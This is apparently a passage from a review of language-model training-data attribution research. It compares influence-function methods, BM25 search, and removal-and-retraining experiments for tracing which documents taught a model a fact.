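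Suppose the model gives the function's value a probability of 0.999 and an ordinary word in the same document a probability of 0.5. The factor 1 − p is 0.001 for the value and 0.5 for the word, so cross-entropy gives the word 500 times as much weight. The negative log-odds removes this factor.

The researchers also scored each token separately and averaged only the ten highest scores in each document. These are the recall figures for plain gradient similarity on a model with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

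| Tokens included | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the CATT datasets, the two changes together raised average recall, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for plain gradient similarity.

The distractors also caused a problem because they had only about 12 tokens each, and dividing a document's score by its length favours short documents. On the datasets with distractors, EK-FAC with the negative log-odds had a recall of 0.18 when averaging scores over all tokens and 0.99 when summing them. Much of the failure with distractors therefore came from dividing by length, which matters less when documents are similar in size.

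The repair worked less well on a second task, in which the model learned invented sorting rules. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to a queue called Birch and all others to Cedar, and the test question uses the word "valise" instead of "suitcase". For one question, changing only the loss moved a relevant document from 1,499th place to 12th out of 1,500. But EK-FAC's average recall rose only from 0.19 to 0.55, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. BM25 again found every document, because features such as the strap appear in both the questions and the documents.

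### From invented facts to real ones

Fine-tuning on these documents, with ten per fact, cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. A method that works on such a heavily specialised model may not work on an ordinary one.

Yu and colleagues therefore also used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, using the negative log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for plain gradient similarity.

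This is better evidence than recall because it measures what happens to a model without the documents. It supports the change of loss much more than the selection of tokens, which altered the drop by at most six points. Ten tokens worked well for the functions and a larger number for the sorting rules, but choosing the number is harder outside a benchmark, where a researcher who doesn't know the true source can't check which is best.

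The improvement may seem odd, because the standard influence formula requires the gradient of the training loss, which was cross-entropy. It probably occurs because the formula estimates the effect of removing one document, which is tiny for a well-learned fact, while the researchers removed many together.

### Removing the sentences behind real facts

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed text about real facts before training. They trained small GPT-2-style models on either 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia or 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable texts. For each dataset, they trained a second model without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, unless that part had at least 30,000 mentions.

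A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the correct answer first in three different wordings. The researchers considered facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times:

| Training text | Facts | Accuracy with all sentences | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% |

The drops of 3 to 4 points look small partly because gains offset many of the losses. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts. The filtered model failed on 261 of these, or 40%, but correctly answered about 160 others that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing the sentences about one fact can also prevent a wrong answer about another. For example, a model that has learned less about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also have contributed,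 because the two models trained on their data in different orders and the researchers trained only one of each.

Even so, about 60% of the known facts survived the removal. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as those with an unusual form of a name, and it left in many sentences about very common entities like France. A model can also infer an answer from related facts or guess the most common answer. Many real facts, unlike the random date of an invented bridge, therefore have no single source that even a perfect attribution method could find.

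The researchers tested the attribution methods only on the 313 facts that the full models knew and the filtered ones did not. They subtracted each sentence's influence on a false statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from its influence on the true one, and examined the ten highest-ranked sentences. Even with the best method, at most 35% of these sentences for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model mentioned both parts of the fact, which a sentence must do to state it. The methods did detect something relevant, because sentences chosen at random from the more than five million searched would almost never mention both parts.

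With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The filter had removed some of the sentences that mentioned one part, so the precision figures understate how often the methods found removed text. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Averaging favored CATT's short distractors in a similar way.

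Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same test on grammar, where the source was clearer. In the 5.6-billion-token model, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in their usual negative contexts cut accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But attribution scores could rank sentences poorly even when removal had a clear effect. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% of the top-ranked sentences contained the construction, compared with 100% for BM25. Many of the other sentences were still related, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn which pronoun fits.

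### Replacing documents partway through training

Retraining from the start is expensive. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from early checkpoints. They chose facts that a model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterward. Then they went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced some of the training documents that came after it and repeated 150 or 500 training steps. The rest of the data and its order stayed the same.

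Replacing the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. This lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed in either case, so the models had not become worse at answering questions in general.

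The researchers also made the opposite change, moving documents with both names forward from the next stretch of training. The models then learned more of those facts early, but not all of them. The researchers also replaced the original documents with ones that express the same relation about other pairs, such as a different country and its capital. This lowered accuracy about as much as using unrelated documents, so learning a fact depended on seeing its particular pair of names.

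The documents from one stretch of training therefore help a model learn a fact, but they are not its only source. The model may have trained on the same pair before the checkpoint, or combined statements from several documents. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only a short stretch of early training, so they could not test what the earlier documents contributed.

The researchers also tested exam questions, which often have no obvious pair of names to search for. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing the highest-ranked documents from a search by meaning lowered it less, to 59.4%. BM25 can therefore find documents that affect a model. Some of the drop may come from losing science text in general, because the replacements were the documents least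 related to the questions. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen documents would show how much.

The researchers also found that some answers changed when they repeated the training on exactly the same data. They had chosen exam questions that the models answered correctly at the checkpoint, but the retrained models got only 78% to 90% of them right, because of small numerical differences between processors. A researcher who removes a document and sees one answer change therefore can't assume that removing the document caused the change.

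### A control for the amount of text removed

Kandpal and colleagues' removal experiment did not show how much of the damage came from training on less text. Oji, Braun and colleagues added a control for this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts. For each fact, the model chose between the correct answer and four similar alternatives, such as the capitals of neighbouring countries.

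| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both parts of a fact | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences that name neither part | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Removing all sentences about the subject caused a drop of 14 points. Removing random sentences did no harm, so the loss of text alone does not explain the drop. Removing only the sentences with both names caused a drop less than half as large. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model can connect two names in neighbouring sentences, which a search for sentences with both names would miss.

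Even with this control, a model that never trains on a person's name in Persian may know the fact from English but fail because it doesn't recognise the name. The researchers tried to test this by replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones containing the name. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, close to the 26.0% of a model with no Persian training. They suggest that the repetitive replacement sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the name or didn't know the fact.

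The model trained without any sentences about the subjects also scored higher when the wrong answers were easier to rule out. It scored 42.4% when they were drawn at random from other facts of the same kind, compared with 32.4% when they were harder. A Persian name, for example, is often enough to pick out an Iranian city from a list of distant ones. Researchers who use easy wrong answers could therefore conclude that a fact survived removal when the model was only guessing well.

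### Comparing planting with attribution

These methods answer different questions, so a good result with one does not replace the others:

| Approach | Question it answers | Access needed | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | How much does a chosen text, at a chosen dose, change a model? | Control of the data before training | The planted text may be unlike ordinary text, and planted items can interfere with one another |
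| Removal and retraining | What would the model have learned without these texts? | The data, a checkpoint or starting point, and the means to retrain | The search misses relevant text or removes too much, and results vary between runs |
| Gradient-based attribution | Which texts probably influenced this output? | The model's parameters and its training data | Errors in the approximation, repeated facts, and documents of very different lengths |
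| Text search | Which texts share words with this question and answer? | The training data | It finds text that had no effect and misses influences that share no words |

Whether planting facts takes more compute than attribution depends on how many questions a researcher has. Bordt and Pawelczyk's run with ten experiments took about 2,900 GPU-hours. Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours on attribution for fine-tuning sets of up to 10,000 documents. Scoring 5,000 of those documents for 200 questions took 39 hours on one processor with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods, and six seconds with BM25. Gradient methods can cover hundreds of millions of passages, as TrackStar does, but only by compressing the gradients. In CATT, stronger compression lowered TRAK's recall from 0.51 to 0.07 when each fact had 50 documents and there were no distractors.

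An advantage of attribution is that a researcher can start after training. But gradient-based attribution requires the model's parameters and training data, and people outside the company that trained a commercial model usually have neither. They could still test the model for unique texts that they had planted on their own websites before the company collected its data.

Attribution scores and retraining also work well together. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest using influence functions to choose which documents to replace before retraining. The scores would only need to identify candidates, which retraining would then test. Schoenegger and Roth's results are a reason to take candidates from more than one kind of attribution method. They found that methods using different information agreed little, whatever the model family or size, and they conclude that each kind captures only part of a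 text's influence.

### The case for attribution

CATT's recall figures may not be typical, because its planted facts are artificial. Its functions are meaningless symbols with one-token answers, and the model trained on each of them about 200 times, whereas knowledge of a real person or country comes from many texts that support one another. But the attribution methods did not do much better in the tests with real facts, where most of the sentences they ranked highest did not mention both parts of the fact.

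A stronger defence is that a document can influence an answer without stating the fact. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France may still teach a model that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite earlier work in which influential examples supported an answer in this way. The removal experiments also lend some support, since in both OLMo 2 and the Persian models, removing all mentions of an entity did much more damage than removing only the sentences or documents with both names.

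This defence could excuse any ranking, though, so it needs a test. A researcher could remove the single-name sentences with the highest scores from one model's data, remove an equal number of randomly chosen sentences with the same name from another's, and retrain both. The scores would add information to a search for the name only if the first model forgot more than the second.

Attribution can also trace behaviour that nobody planted. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When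 Coalson and colleagues penalised only the 2% of tokens that formed dense toxic clusters, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. As in CATT, the useful information was in a small share of the tokens.

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it helps them choose better pretraining data. A list of influential documents helps little with that because it describes one finished run. A document that helped the model build an ability early in training may be redundant later, and one that contributed nothing may become useful once the model has learned more. The researchers instead want developers to look for a property the influential documents share, turn it into a rule for selecting text, and test that rule on new data.

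They also say their position fails if rules found through attribution do not beat simpler ones, such as selecting text with a small classifier, when both use the same total compute, including the compute spent discovering the rule. They report no such comparison, and their main example does not settle the question. Coalson's group used the same collection of text to find the toxic tokens and to test the remedy, so nobody knows whether the remedy would transfer to other text or beat a toxicity filter that needs little compute.

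This is a sensible test for a developer, and it avoids the problem that many facts have no single source. But as Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, a selection rule can improve the next model even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The test would therefore not help an author who wants to know whether a model learned from their book, since a claim for payment or deletion depends on identifying the right document.
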